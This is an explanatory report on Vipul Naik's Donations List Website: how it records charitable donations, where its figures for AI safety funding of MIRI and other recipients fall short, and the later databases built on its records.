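# Vipul Naik's Donations List Website and its record of AI safety funding

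## How the site was built, 2017 to 2019

The Donations List Website is a free online database of charitable donations. Each entry gives the donor, the recipient (which the site calls the "donee"), the amount, the date and the source. Vipul Naik created and runs the site, and Issa Rice has worked on it with him since the early days. The site covers large foundations and private individuals, many of them from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the uses of money and time that do the most good. The movement supports AI safety, among other causes, so the site has become a place to look up who funded AI safety work.

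Naik asks anyone who shares the site's data to note that the data is preliminary and not fully checked. This applies to every figure from the database, including those in the old exports Rice posted while building it.

This report often mentions Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and GiveWell. Open Philanthropy is a large funder of AI safety, global health and other causes. Good Ventures, the foundation set up by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays out the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. According to the encyclopedia article *Open Philanthropy*, the organization took that name in 2014, while it was still a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and began operating independently in 2017. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

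The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations from many people and passes them on, mostly as small grants and often for AI safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Until early 2013 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and older fundraising threads use that name. Open Philanthropy and many individuals have funded it.

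### Why a separate record

Funders already published their own grants. Open Philanthropy, for instance, lists each grant's size, recipient and purpose, such as $130,000 to the university ETH Zürich for a benchmark of whether AI agents can design and carry out attacks that overcome published defenses. These lists work well for looking up a funder's grants, but to find out who else supports a recipient, a reader has to search the list of every funder that might have given.

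Gifts from individuals were harder to find. In March 2019 Rice (riceissa on GitHub) listed the 56 individuals and couples who had a profile in the database. The field for a donations page was empty for 41 of them, and some of the other 15 had donation information spread over several pages. Ajeya Cotra's entry has "no single location" in that field, followed by a profile page, a GiveWell blog post on staff giving and a forum post about donor lotteries. Elizabeth Van Nostrand's lists three blog posts, each from a different December. The notes for one early MIRI supporter cite a comment on a 2012 fundraising thread to connect a forum username to a real person. Other gifts appeared only on the pages where charities thank their supporters.

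Rice had also run into the problem as a reader. No single place listed the donations of Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, until the site compiled them.

### The work and who paid for it

Development began in January 2017. Rice compiled the first set of donations, and Naik paid for the work. Rice received $1,645 for tasks on the site in 2017, about $2,007 in 2018 and about $422 in 2019, in addition to a stipend not tied to any single project. Naik published the payments by month, with breakdowns by type of work and by project.

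By January 2018 Naik had spent around $75,000 on contract work, most of it unrelated to the site. In *Donation history*, Naik does not count this spending as donations because it pays for "work that I directly control". Peter Hurford, another donor on the site, does count sponsored contract work in a personal list of donations, but Naik wrote that the site left those items out. According to notes that riceissa exported in March 2019, however, the database includes the sponsored work and lists the individual contractor as the recipient instead of the charity named on Hurford's page. Hurford's total on the site depends on whether this work is included, and either the rule changed between the two descriptions or one of them was out of date.

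### From an announcement to a web page

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy made a $500,000 grant to MIRI for general support and published a page about it on its website. To add a grant like this to the Donations List Website, someone working on the site reads the funder's page and writes the grant into a text file as a command in SQL, the standard language for databases. The file is stored in a public repository with the site's code. Loading the files fills a MySQL database, and when a visitor opens a page, PHP scripts query that database and display the results as tables.

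Database queries that riceissa posted in August 2017 show how the MIRI grant was recorded at that stage. The row has a donor, a donee, an amount (500000.00), a donation date (2016-08-01) and the web address of Open Philanthropy's announcement, which lets a reader check the row against its source. The day of the month is almost certainly a placeholder, since all 88 dates in a related table fall on the first of a month. Donations can also have a cause area, such as AI safety, and an "influencer", meaning a person or body whose advice led someone else to give.

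The related table holds disclosures. Open Philanthropy used to announce when people on its side had ties to a recipient, and the site recorded each person in a separate row. The MIRI grant has six rows with names and one without.

Rice's queries also show how easily such tables produce a wrong total. The first query matched every disclosure to its grant and added up the grants for each person. The total for Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and was then leading Open Philanthropy, was $96.2 million. But some grants had several Karnofsky disclosures, so the query counted a $30 million grant to OpenAI three times and a $2.97 million grant to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology twice. Once Rice removed the repeats, the total fell to $33.3 million over three grants. Karnofsky had a disclosed tie on these grants but neither gave nor received the money. A stricter version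 of the query, which also required the web addresses to match, left four disclosures without a matching grant.

### The pages

Rice described the site for readers in a tutorial on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. Apart from a page about the site itself, it has five main kinds of page:

| Page | What it lists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main page | Totals across the whole database | The default view, with the top 30 donors, donees and cause areas |
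| Donor | Donations from one giver | Open Philanthropy, with its table of disclosures |
| Donee | Donations to one recipient | LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt version of a discussion forum |
| Donor–donee | Donations from one giver to one recipient, plus documents that mention both | Open Philanthropy to MIRI |
| Influencer | Donations that followed one adviser's recommendation | Chloe Cockburn, who worked on criminal justice grants at Open Philanthropy |

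The main page has two other display modes. The "individual-scale" mode leaves out foundations and other groups so that grants of many millions don't obscure personal gifts. The "full" mode shows everything. An organization that both receives and makes donations, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, has a separate page for each role.

Most pages also accept a cause-area filter, which can limit the tables to one area, such as AI safety. Donee pages don't have this filter because most recipients work in a single area. Rice called the labeling "somewhat ad hoc", and the same cause area sometimes appeared under different wordings, so filtering on one wording may miss donations labeled with another.

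GiveWell recommends charities and publishes an estimate of its "money moved", the donations it believes it caused. The site stores this estimate separately from the donations themselves. Unlike the other influencer pages, GiveWell's can therefore show the estimate alongside donations the site has found in the records of donors or of recipient charities, such as the Against Malaria Foundation.

A gap between the two numbers could mean that GiveWell claimed too much. But a gap would appear even if its figure were exactly right, because many of its donors give privately and the site has no record of their donations. So, provided the rows behind it are correct, the amount accounted for is better read as a minimum than as a test of GiveWell's claim. At the time of the tutorial, GiveWell was the only adviser whose claims were on the site. Animal Charity Evaluators, which does similar work for animal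 charities, also published money-moved figures, which Rice listed among the data still to add. For other influencers, the page lists donations without a comparison.

In July 2018, Rice also experimented with comparing donors by whom they fund. The script in *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018) builds a table with a row for each donor, a column for each donee and the total given in each cell. It then sorts the donors into ten groups with k-means, a method that puts rows with similar numbers together. The tutorial mentions pages comparing two donors or two donees as one way the site might present its data better.

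### What gets in and what does not

The site lists a donation only if it interests Naik and is either public or comes with permission to share it. The database includes Naik's own donations, with a note disclosing who created the site.

A missing entry does not show that no donation was made. If the site lists no gift to MIRI from someone in a given year, that person may have given nothing, given privately, announced the gift somewhere neither Naik nor Rice had looked, or announced it after the last update. Rice described the updating schedule as "somewhat arbitrary". Coverage can be partial even for donors the site tracks. The Gates Foundation reports some of its grants through the International Aid Transparency Initiative, a shared format for aid data, and those were easy to import. Its other grants were difficult to process one by one.

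Entries on the site could be incomplete or untidy. The July 2018 export that riceissa used for the grouping script has many totals marked NULL, the database's marker for an empty field. For example, it lists Karnofsky's gifts to the Against Malaria Foundation without an amount. The script changes each NULL to zero before it compares donors, so a gift of unknown size looks the same as no gift. This does little harm in an experiment, but it would be a mistake in a count of who supports whom.

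Recipient names also cause problems. In the same export, Gordon Irlam gives $100 to "Grameen Foundation USA" and another $100 to "Grammen Foundation USA", which the database treats as separate recipients. Aaron Gertler's $1,515 to Evidence Action, GiveDirectly and the Against Malaria Foundation is listed as one donation to a single recipient whose name combines all three. The entry doesn't show how the money was split, and a search for the exact name of any one of the three would miss it.

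On January 21, 2019, someone compared the site's totals for three of the 56 profiles (Irlam, Hurford, and the couple Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise) with the totals those donors publish. According to the notes exported by riceissa, the totals agreed after the checker allowed for known differences, such as $220 that Hurford spent on helping someone attend a conference, which the site omits. There is no such check in the notes on the other profiles, though someone may have made one without recording it.

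When Rice wrote the tutorial, the site was still in what Rice called a "pre-release state", and both authors were adding data and features. They planned to launch it by the end of December 2019, but the launch was later delayed. Half of the post is a request for feedback on what to do first. The options included adding more foundations and individuals, cleaning up the cause areas and making updates more regular.

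## What the site records about money for AI safety

MIRI is a good test of the record because nearly every kind of AI safety donor has given to it, and it publishes its own list of contributors to compare with the site's entries. The July 2018 amounts below come from totals that riceissa exported from the site's database, and Naik's caveat about preliminary data applies to all of them. That export has no rows for Open Philanthropy, so the grant amounts come from MIRI and the funders.

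### MIRI's donors since 2001

MIRI, then named SIAI, began accepting donations in April 2001 after receiving tax-exempt status, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The site's donor notes, which riceissa exported in 2019, list Edwin Evans, a software engineer who later chaired MIRI's board, as a supporter as early as late 2001. They also list Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and investor Peter Thiel among the earlier wealthy backers of work on AI risk.

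The largest MIRI donor in the 2018 export is the Thiel Foundation, with $1,627,000. The export also lists $604,500 from Tallinn, $525,000 from the software developer Loren Merritt and $475,080 from Evans. It has one undated total for each donor-recipient pair, so it doesn't separate gifts to SIAI from later gifts to MIRI.

For most of these gifts, the main public document is the page where MIRI thanks its donors. The export's totals for the Thiel Foundation and several other donors who had stopped giving by 2018 exactly match those in MIRI's *Top Contributors*. The site probably took these totals from an earlier version of the same page. If so, the match shows only that someone copied the figures correctly, and they could still be wrong.

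The export has $252 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, but the November 2021 version of MIRI's *Top Contributors* has $250,252. The difference is exactly $250,000, which looks like a single grant that the export missed. The export also has $309,000 from Investling Group, which is on neither the 2021 nor the 2026 version of MIRI's list. MIRI names only donors who wish to be recognized, so Investling Group may have asked to come off the list, or MIRI may now credit the money to another name.

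The documentation is much better from 2016. Open Philanthropy published a page for each of its grants to MIRI, usually with reasons. It made the 2016 grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about MIRI's research, after a review of five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, soon after a $300,000 gift from an individual, Blake Borgeson. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a larger renewal. In 2018 Open Philanthropy funded stipends for programmers considering a move into AI safety, and by 2020 it was setting the grant amount from the combined judgments of a committee.

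Funds that pass on other people's money form the newest group of donors. The 2018 export lists $200,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), and MIRI's 2021 list shows $1,101,000. The LTFF had given $678,994 by 2021 and $788,994 by April 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Tallinn mainly finances, isn't on the 2021 list. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* put SFF's giving at nearly $900,000 as of July 2022, and MIRI's 2026 figure is $3,372,000.

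The LTFF has published payout reports in which its grantmakers explain their decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a table listing the source of the money, the project, the amount and the charity that receives it.

MIRI's list of names omits anonymous donors, however much they give. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* covers donors of at least $500,000, and its first entry is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021. Open Philanthropy is second. The entries appear to be ordered by amount given, so a sum of the named donors would probably leave out MIRI's largest donor.

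### Checking Open Philanthropy's total

Open Philanthropy's entry on MIRI's list is the easiest to check, because Open Philanthropy published the amount of each grant. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the 2019 amount.

| Year of award | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | General support | $500,000 |
| 2017 | General support over three years | $3,750,000 |
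| 2018 | Retraining project | $150,000 |
| 2019 | General support over two years | $2,652,500 |
| 2020 | General support over two years | $7,703,750 |
| **Sum** | | **$14,756,250** |

MIRI's figure for Open Philanthropy was $14,758,050 in November 2021, only $1,800 more than this sum. In April 2026 the figure was $15,925,143, which is $1,168,893 more than the same sum.

The most likely source of the extra money is AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The project works at MIRI, and some of its funders pay MIRI on its behalf. Open Philanthropy described a $100,000 grant in 2018 as going to AI Impacts "via" MIRI, and Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* uses the same wording for a $50,000 grant.

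Open Philanthropy lists six grants to AI Impacts. Five of them add up to $1,166,893, leaving out the $345,000 grant for a survey of AI experts. Open Philanthropy's total rose by $1,167,093 between the two versions of MIRI's list, which is $200 more than the sum of those five grants. Six grants can be combined in only 64 ways, so a match this close is unlikely to be chance.

Two other donors fit the same pattern. FLI's total on MIRI's list rose by $162,000. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of AI Impacts*, a copy of an SFF record from 2023, attributes the same amount to FLI for AI Impacts through MIRI. Tallinn's total rose by $546,000, and Longterm Wiki lists a $546K grant to AI Impacts from July 2022.

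This is an inference, since MIRI doesn't break down its totals. It also requires MIRI to have changed its method after 2021, because three of the five grants, worth $182,000 together, date from 2016 to 2020, and the 2021 figure is too low to include them. It is unclear why MIRI would leave out the survey grant. But if the explanation is right, only $2,000 of the $15.9 million remains unaccounted for.

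Open Philanthropy treats AI Impacts as the recipient of such grants, while MIRI seems to count the money as its own. Both are reasonable, but the site sorts donations by recipient, so following the funder for some grants and MIRI for others would make both recipients' totals wrong.

MIRI also credits donors with the matching funds their gifts brought in, so a donor's total can be higher than what that donor gave. This could account for the last $2,000, though nothing confirms it. The list leaves out anyone who gave less than $5,000. This doesn't affect Open Philanthropy's line, but MIRI names fewer than 200 of its 4,813 contributors, so the whole list will add up to less than MIRI has received.

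The date of an award can also differ from the date of payment. When MIRI (2020) announced the $7.7 million grant, it was still due about $1.06 million that year from its 2019 grant. It counted the two sums as an average of $4.38 million a year over two years, roughly 60% of its expected budget. A chart by award date would put all $7.7 million in 2020 and nothing in 2021. MIRI called the $1.06 million the second half of the 2019 grant, but half of the published $2,652,500 is about $1.33 million. An increase to the award after the first announcement would explain the difference.

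The recorded amount of a grant can depend on who is listed as the donor. MIRI's 2020 grant totaled $7.7 million, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who was working with Open Philanthropy at the time. Someone who copied only Good Ventures' figure would miss Delo's money, and someone who entered that figure and the $7.7 million as separate grants would count $6.2 million twice. MIRI's 2021 total is consistent with these figures only if MIRI credited the whole $7.7 million to Open Philanthropy.

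### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the site's AI safety donations can count the same money twice, because some recipients pass money on to others. Open Philanthropy has given money to BERI and the LTFF, and both have given money to MIRI. If Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $100 and the LTFF passed it on to MIRI, the site would correctly record two donations of $100. The total would be $200, although MIRI would have only $100 to spend.

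A total for MIRI alone would still be correct, because only one of those donations went to MIRI. But it would credit the $100 to the LTFF and understate how much of MIRI's money came from Open Philanthropy, which is why Rice once searched the data for such indirect funding. BERI and the LTFF together account for $1,889,994 on MIRI's 2026 list. Open Philanthropy could have supplied at most that amount through them, and probably supplied much less, because both had other donors.

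Counting only by original donor or only by final recipient avoids double counting. The first method includes what Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and individuals give, but not what BERI, the LTFF and SFF pass on. The second counts money when it reaches the people who will do the work, so it leaves out grants to the funds in between. The two totals can differ in any one year, since a fund may hold money for a while or spend some of it on other causes. Deciding who is a final recipient also takes some judgment. MIRI usually is one, but the 2018 export lists a grant of $3,793.15 from MIRI to AI Safety Camp, a training program for new researchers.

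McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, applied the rule to the LTFF. The post uses the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funders to estimate yearly spending on AI safety, which McAleese limits to research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks. About half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, so McAleese removed that money from Open Philanthropy's column and kept the LTFF's own grants. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million, and the LTFF spent an estimated $4.3 million on AI safety. Without the correction, up to $3.1 million would have been counted twice that year.

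McAleese notes that SFF also gave to the LTFF but describes no similar correction for SFF. *July 2021*, an LTFF payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF. If McAleese's data counted that money as AI safety spending by SFF, some of it would appear again in the LTFF's column.

Government money could also be counted twice. McAleese reports that the US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, of which $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. The post lists this program separately from the main chart, so the $5 million is counted twice only if a reader adds the two together.

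These corrections are small compared with the effect of choosing what to include. McAleese's chart leaves out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that FLI received in 2021, almost twice the post's $336 million estimate of Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending up to 2024. It also leaves out individual donors, small funds and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese calls the estimates "probably conservative" for this reason.

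A funder can make this easier by listing the original donors, the project and the charity that takes the payment in separate columns, as SFF does in its own table. Readers can then total the money by donor or by recipient without guessing. In SFF's 2026 round, for example, AI Impacts received $112,000 from Tallinn and $239,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, with MIRI as the receiving charity.

### Open Philanthropy's disclosures

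Readers can use the site's table of disclosures to look up every Open Philanthropy grant where a given person had a tie, or everyone with a tie to a given recipient. According to Rice's tutorial, *Donations List Website*, no other donor had such a table.

The rows that riceissa matched to donations in August 2017 include six grants for work on AI risk, awarded between August 2015 and July 2017. With repeats removed, the 2016 grant to MIRI has the most disclosures:

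| Recipient | Disclosures |
|---|---|
| MIRI | 7 |
| FLI | 5 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3 |
| OpenAI | 3 |
| George Mason University | 2 |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | 2 |

Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey each appear on four of the six. Paul Christiano appears on the grants to MIRI and OpenAI. The field was small, and the people advising on or making these grants often knew the people who received them. Riceissa's queries don't show what the ties were, such as a former job or a friendship, or whether they affected a decision.

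The table stops in 2017 because Open Philanthropy has generally left relationship disclosures out of its public write-ups since August of that year. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization's thinking about what information is important to share had changed, and that some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy of our staff and ...". Open Philanthropy also removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that were important for understanding a grant, and said it might still publish new ones where they would help others learn from its work.

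More generally, Open Philanthropy said it had stopped writing about every grant in detail because it expected similar benefits from sharing less. Its explanation is now on Coefficient Giving's website.

The site's data predates the removal, so it may include disclosures that Open Philanthropy no longer publishes. If the grant page linked from one of these rows lacks the disclosure, a reader would need an archived copy of the page to check it.

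Of the five grants to MIRI, only the $500,000 one from 2016 has disclosures in riceissa's data. The other four total about $14.3 million, and their missing rows are not evidence that the ties had ended. Open Philanthropy still requires grant investigators to disclose relationships internally before it approves a grant. It asks them to update their lists of relationships at least once a year, and its legal team decides which conflicts need action. An investigator may have to tell the people approving the grant, get an independent review or withdraw from the decision.

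## Who used the data, and for what, up to 2023

Rice is also the Donations List Website's best-documented early user. In October 2017 Rice started AI Watch, a website that tracks activity in AI safety, and later expanded the work to other causes as Org Watch. Rice used the donation records to find people who might well belong in a directory of the field, such as recipients of AI safety grants and donors to MIRI. This sped up data collection, though Rice doesn't estimate by how much. The names were only leads, since a gift to MIRI doesn't show that the donor works on AI safety.

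Rice looked up Buterin's donations and those of the pseudonymous writer gwern. Rice already knew the tables well, so these uses are weak evidence that a newcomer would find the site helpful.

### Looking for indirect funding of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's direct grants to MIRI were easy to look up. Rice's most ambitious search was for Open Philanthropy money that might also have reached MIRI through two kinds of intermediary.

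The first was an organization, such as BERI, that had received money from Open Philanthropy and had also donated to MIRI. You can find these organizations from donation records alone by checking which of Open Philanthropy's grantees also appear among MIRI's donors.

The second was a person who worked for an organization that Open Philanthropy funded and who gave to MIRI personally. Donation records don't normally include employers, so Rice also needed Org Watch. The search has to link a grant from Open Philanthropy to an organization, that organization to someone who worked there, and that person to a gift to MIRI. Programmers call this a join, which combines rows from different tables when they share a value, in this case the name of an organization or a person.

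Suppose Open Philanthropy provides half of an organization's budget, and an employee who earns $80,000 there gives $4,000 to MIRI. The join would return the $4,000 gift. You could then attribute half of it to Open Philanthropy, assuming that each dollar of salary has the same mix of sources as the whole budget. But the employee may have given from savings, or might have given as much while working elsewhere. In any case, the employee chose MIRI, while Open Philanthropy funded the organization's work and had no say in how its staff spent their wages.

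Organizations are a harder case because Open Philanthropy may have funded one so that it would pass the money on. But the two donation records show only that both payments happened. Showing that Open Philanthropy directed the second payment would require further evidence, such as a grant agreement that names MIRI.

Joining the datasets can also produce errors. MIRI was receiving donations long before Open Philanthropy existed, so a search that ignores dates could match a gift with a grant made a decade later. Someone who worked at two funded organizations would appear twice, so adding up the results would count that person's gift twice, much as repeated disclosures inflated Karnofsky's total. The search would also miss a donor who appears under a username in one dataset and a real name in the other.

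Rice described the search as "some exploration" and reported no names or amounts from it. This kind of search is good for finding connections to investigate, but a total based on it would need a lot of checking.

A reader who commented on Rice's tutorial wanted to know where their own funding ultimately came from, so that they could be open about it with people outside effective altruism. The site was the first source they had found that let them trace the money "rather accurately". This is easier than Rice's search because the reader already knew about the last payment and only had to work backward from it. If the money came through a pooled fund such as the LTFF, though, the records can show who gave to the fund but not whose dollars paid for a particular grant.

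### OpenBook

In early 2023 Rachel Weinberg launched OpenBook, a website for searching about 4,000 grants connected with effective altruism. Naik and Rice had compiled most of the data and made it open source. In the launch post, *OpenBook*, Weinberg wrote that this meant she "mostly just had to build the UI" (user interface). She admired their work but thought their site made things hard to find.

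Visitors could search OpenBook by donor, recipient or cause area, and could submit missing donations. Each organization had one page showing both the grants it had received and those it had made. The Donations List Website puts these on separate pages, so OpenBook made it easier to see when an organization like BERI was passing money on.

Weinberg also added the previous year's grants from Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds (the platform that includes the LTFF), because the site wasn't fully up to date. She removed some donations by Buterin and the Gates Foundation because they dominated the data and "weren't very EA". Removing them makes sense for a website about effective altruism, but totals from OpenBook and the Donations List Website can therefore differ even if both copied every grant correctly. Weinberg didn't list the donations she removed, so an AI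 safety total from OpenBook might be missing some of Buterin's gifts.

Readers of the launch post soon reported problems. Some were in the data and others were in the new interface:

| Problem | Where it was | Weinberg's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Centre for Effective Altruism" and "Center for Effective Altruism" were separate recipients, as were two versions of the Against Malaria Foundation's name | Data | Reported it fixed |
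| Funders used different cause labels, and some used none | Data | Already planned to standardize them |
| Many cause labels were wrong | Probably the interface, which mixed up labels after a search | Reported it fixed |
| Going back from a grant cleared the search | Interface | Said this would be more difficult to fix |
| Grants wouldn't open in new tabs | Interface | Fixed it |
| The website wouldn't load for one reader | Unclear | Suggested a slow connection, which the reader doubted |

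The duplicate names matter most to anyone adding up grants, because they split a recipient's total in two. They may have come from the Donations List Website, which had similar problems in 2018, or from combining its data with newer grants that used different spellings. The wrong labels looked worse, but Weinberg believed the correct ones were still in the database and would appear on each grant's own page.

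The missing and inconsistent labels were harder to deal with. One reader suggested sorting every grant into a few broad categories that add up to 100%, and had already done much of this work. A grant for both AI safety and biosecurity could then count partly toward each. Someone would still have to decide how to split it, and a funder's one-line description may provide little information for that decision.

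When a reader asked about maintenance, Weinberg said she probably didn't want to spend more than about three hours a month on updates. Open Philanthropy and EA Funds publish their grants as spreadsheet files, and she already had scripts to read them. Other funders' grants would have to be entered by hand. She expected to add only major funds and not to search people's blogs for smaller donations, though she might get some by connecting to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. OpenBook therefore included the records of individual giving that Naik and Rice had built up, but Weinberg had no firm plan for keeping them current.

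### Use in research

Two 2023 studies traced money across effective altruism without relying directly on the Donations List Website. One got some of its data through OpenBook, and the other used funders' own records.

The first, published in June, estimated how much funders had spent on building the effective altruism movement since 2012. Its author credited OpenBook with making the work more efficient and at first counted only the individual donors listed there. The records of those donors probably came from Naik and Rice, because the grants Weinberg added were from institutions.

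In July the author raised the original total of $245 million to $290 million, after receiving private records from several donors and broadening the definition of movement building to include part of the spending of groups such as GiveWell. The share from "other donors", mostly individuals and small foundations, rose from 1.5% to 9.6%, or from roughly $4 million to $28 million. Most of what these donors gave was absent from the public record. These figures are for movement building, and the gap for AI safety could be larger or smaller.

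The author had called the first version preliminary but later felt that readers may have taken the numbers as more final than they were. The same can happen with the site's data, since people can easily repeat a figure without Naik's caveat.

In the second study, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Gleiberman argues that the movement presented itself to the public as an effort against global poverty, while its leaders had prioritized AI safety and other risks to humanity's future from the beginning. The evidence is mostly what members wrote, but Gleiberman also traced funding through sources such as funders' grant databases and tax forms, and did not cite the Donations List Website.

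McAleese also went to the original records, which can include grants that a copy lacks. Gleiberman noticed that Open Philanthropy's $22.8 million grant for a conference venue near Oxford was dated December 2021 but didn't appear in its database until February 2023. Anyone who copied the database in January 2023 would have missed the grant. A later update could miss it too if it covered only grants awarded in the past year. To catch such grants, the person maintaining a copy has to compare the whole list at each update.

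### A payment for past work

A few months after launching OpenBook, Weinberg proposed paying Naik $2,500 for the work already done on the Donations List Website. She posted the proposal, *Donations List Website (retroactive)*, on Manifund, a website where donors can fund charitable projects. It set $2,500 as both the minimum and the goal, and listed a closing date of October 7, 2023. A single offer covered the full amount.

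The money was a reward that Naik could spend however he liked. Weinberg thought it was probably less than a fair hourly rate, and it was also less than the roughly $4,070 Naik had paid Rice for tasks on the site from 2017 to 2019. She hoped that regularly rewarding useful projects after they were finished would encourage people to start them. She declared no conflict of interest, though she noted that OpenBook was built on Naik's data and that she probably wouldn't have made it if she'd had to collect the data herself. That made her well placed to judge the data's usefulness, but also one of the people who had benefited most from it.

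Her main argument for transparency was that public information builds more trust and prompts more feedback when people can use it easily. She expected a combined database to help applicants work out which funders support projects like theirs, and to help grantmakers check what a project has already received.

Weinberg also pointed out that people in effective altruism had asked for a database like this, that some had compiled their own, and that OpenBook had been well received. This is reasonable evidence of demand, but weaker evidence that the data improves decisions, because asking for a database or praising one takes little effort.

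She gave two examples, neither about AI safety funding. The first was that Naik had donated to animal welfare because the data suggested it was the most neglected area. The second was that OpenBook had caused Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, to publicly change his mind about Slime Mold Time Mold, a blog that was investigating whether lithium contributes to obesity. His earlier view was probably the one in the post *(briefly) RaDVaC and SMTM, two things we should be doing*, which recommended funding the lithium research with "$200K maybe". Weinberg doesn't explain what Yudkowsky learned from OpenBook or what he concluded, so the second example depends on her account.

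Her main reservation was that "almost all of the value is left on the table" unless someone makes the data easier to use and analyzes it. OpenBook had made the data somewhat easier to use. The payment didn't require Naik to work on usability or analysis, and Weinberg said it would be a loss if the project ended there.

The proposal also had to address how the project could do harm. Weinberg could think of little beyond taking Naik's time away from something more valuable, but she did consider that openness might damage effective altruism's reputation. If it did, she replied, "the reputation kind of ought to be damaged". If the money was going to reasonable places, she expected openness to increase trust on balance.

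This is a good answer when the published data is accurate and the grants really are bad. But a mislabeled grant or a gift counted twice can make a sensible funder look careless, and OpenBook's readers found wrong labels and duplicate names soon after it launched. Her answer also doesn't cover privacy, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for no longer publishing most relationship disclosures. A defensible grant can still involve personal details that the people concerned would rather keep private.

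## The site and its successors, 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, the Donations List Website's main page listed July 2026 as the end of the first round of development, more than six years after the launch date in Rice's tutorial. That August, Manifund released a new database built partly on Naik's records and, at Naik's request, repeated the caveat Naik usually gave. So even if the first round ended on time, Naik wasn't yet treating the data as vetted.

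In April, the main page's table of donations by cause area and year listed about $20.9 billion that had not yet been labeled with a cause. It was under "FIXME", a word programmers use to mark something to correct later. This is about six times all the AI safety funding in Manifund's database, so most of it is almost certainly for other causes. Much of it may come from large foundations such as Gates and Ford, whose grants the site also collects. But filtering the site by "AI safety" would miss any AI safety grants still marked FIXME, and the total doesn't show how many there are.

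The same table has no global health donations for 2022 or 2023, although funders kept giving. *Historical EA funding data* (Rubens, 2025) combines the grant lists of several effective altruism funders, and a commenter calculated from it that global health funding was only 9% lower in 2024 than in 2022.

A reader of Rice's tutorial had warned that the lists would need "a lot of ongoing attention" and asked whether Naik and Rice would look for funding. Rice replied that they were open to it. Another commenter had contributed $645. Rice also listed four earlier efforts to compile or analyze such information, all apparently last updated between June 2017 and February 2018, and hoped that one continually updated site could replace them.

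### Updating by script

Newer databases save labor by copying funders' data automatically. *EA Grants Database* (Foerster, 2026) announced a website that collects grants from major effective altruism funders. The website uses only data that those funders are likely to maintain anyway, and Foerster can update it in seconds by running a script. But it covers only funders that publish their grants or totals, and it has no equivalent of the personal gifts on Naik's site.

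Scripts also make mistakes. In the first few days, one reader noticed that the script seemed to have misread the smallest grants. Another found no Coefficient Giving grants since September, though Coefficient's fund pages had newer ones. Foerster reported fixing each problem within hours. A single correction to a script can repair many rows at once, while someone cleaning up a hand-typed record has to find each misspelled name.

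Manifund's database, Trace, is more ambitious. According to *Announcing Trace*, Trace's makers kept needing to know how much an organization had raised and when. They listed five similar databases, including Naik's, Foerster's and OpenBook, but found none comprehensive enough. When it launched in August 2026, Trace covered $2.8 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. By November 1, it covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

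Trace combines funders' grant lists with tax filings, recipients' announcements, Jeff Kaufman's personal donations and data from Naik's site. Software collects most of this regularly. Each source has a "last updated" date, which is August 24, 2026 for both the Donations List Website and the archived website of the FTX Future Fund, a defunct funder. The date therefore probably shows when Manifund last copied the data, and isn't evidence that Naik added anything that month.

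AI assigns most of Trace's cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. This avoids a backlog like the site's $20.9 billion in unlabeled grants, but it can make errors harder to notice, because a wrong label looks like a correct one. The site's "FIXME" at least shows that a grant still needs a label.

| Database | Main sources | Updating | Scope | Giving that funders don't itemize |
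|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donations List Website | Funders' pages, personal donation lists, charities' acknowledgments | Largely by hand | Many causes | Left out, apart from GiveWell's separate money-moved figures |
| EA Grants Database | Data from major funders | A script that Foerster runs | Effective altruism | Totals, where funders publish them |
| Trace | Funders' lists, tax filings, recipients, Naik's site | Mostly automatic | AI safety, with partial coverage of other causes | Marked estimates |

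Another 2026 project, grantmaking.ai, focuses on work that still needs money. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of AI safety funding opportunities, with information to help funders judge them. In its first round, grantmaking.ai distributed $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications. Trace uses grantmaking.ai as a source.

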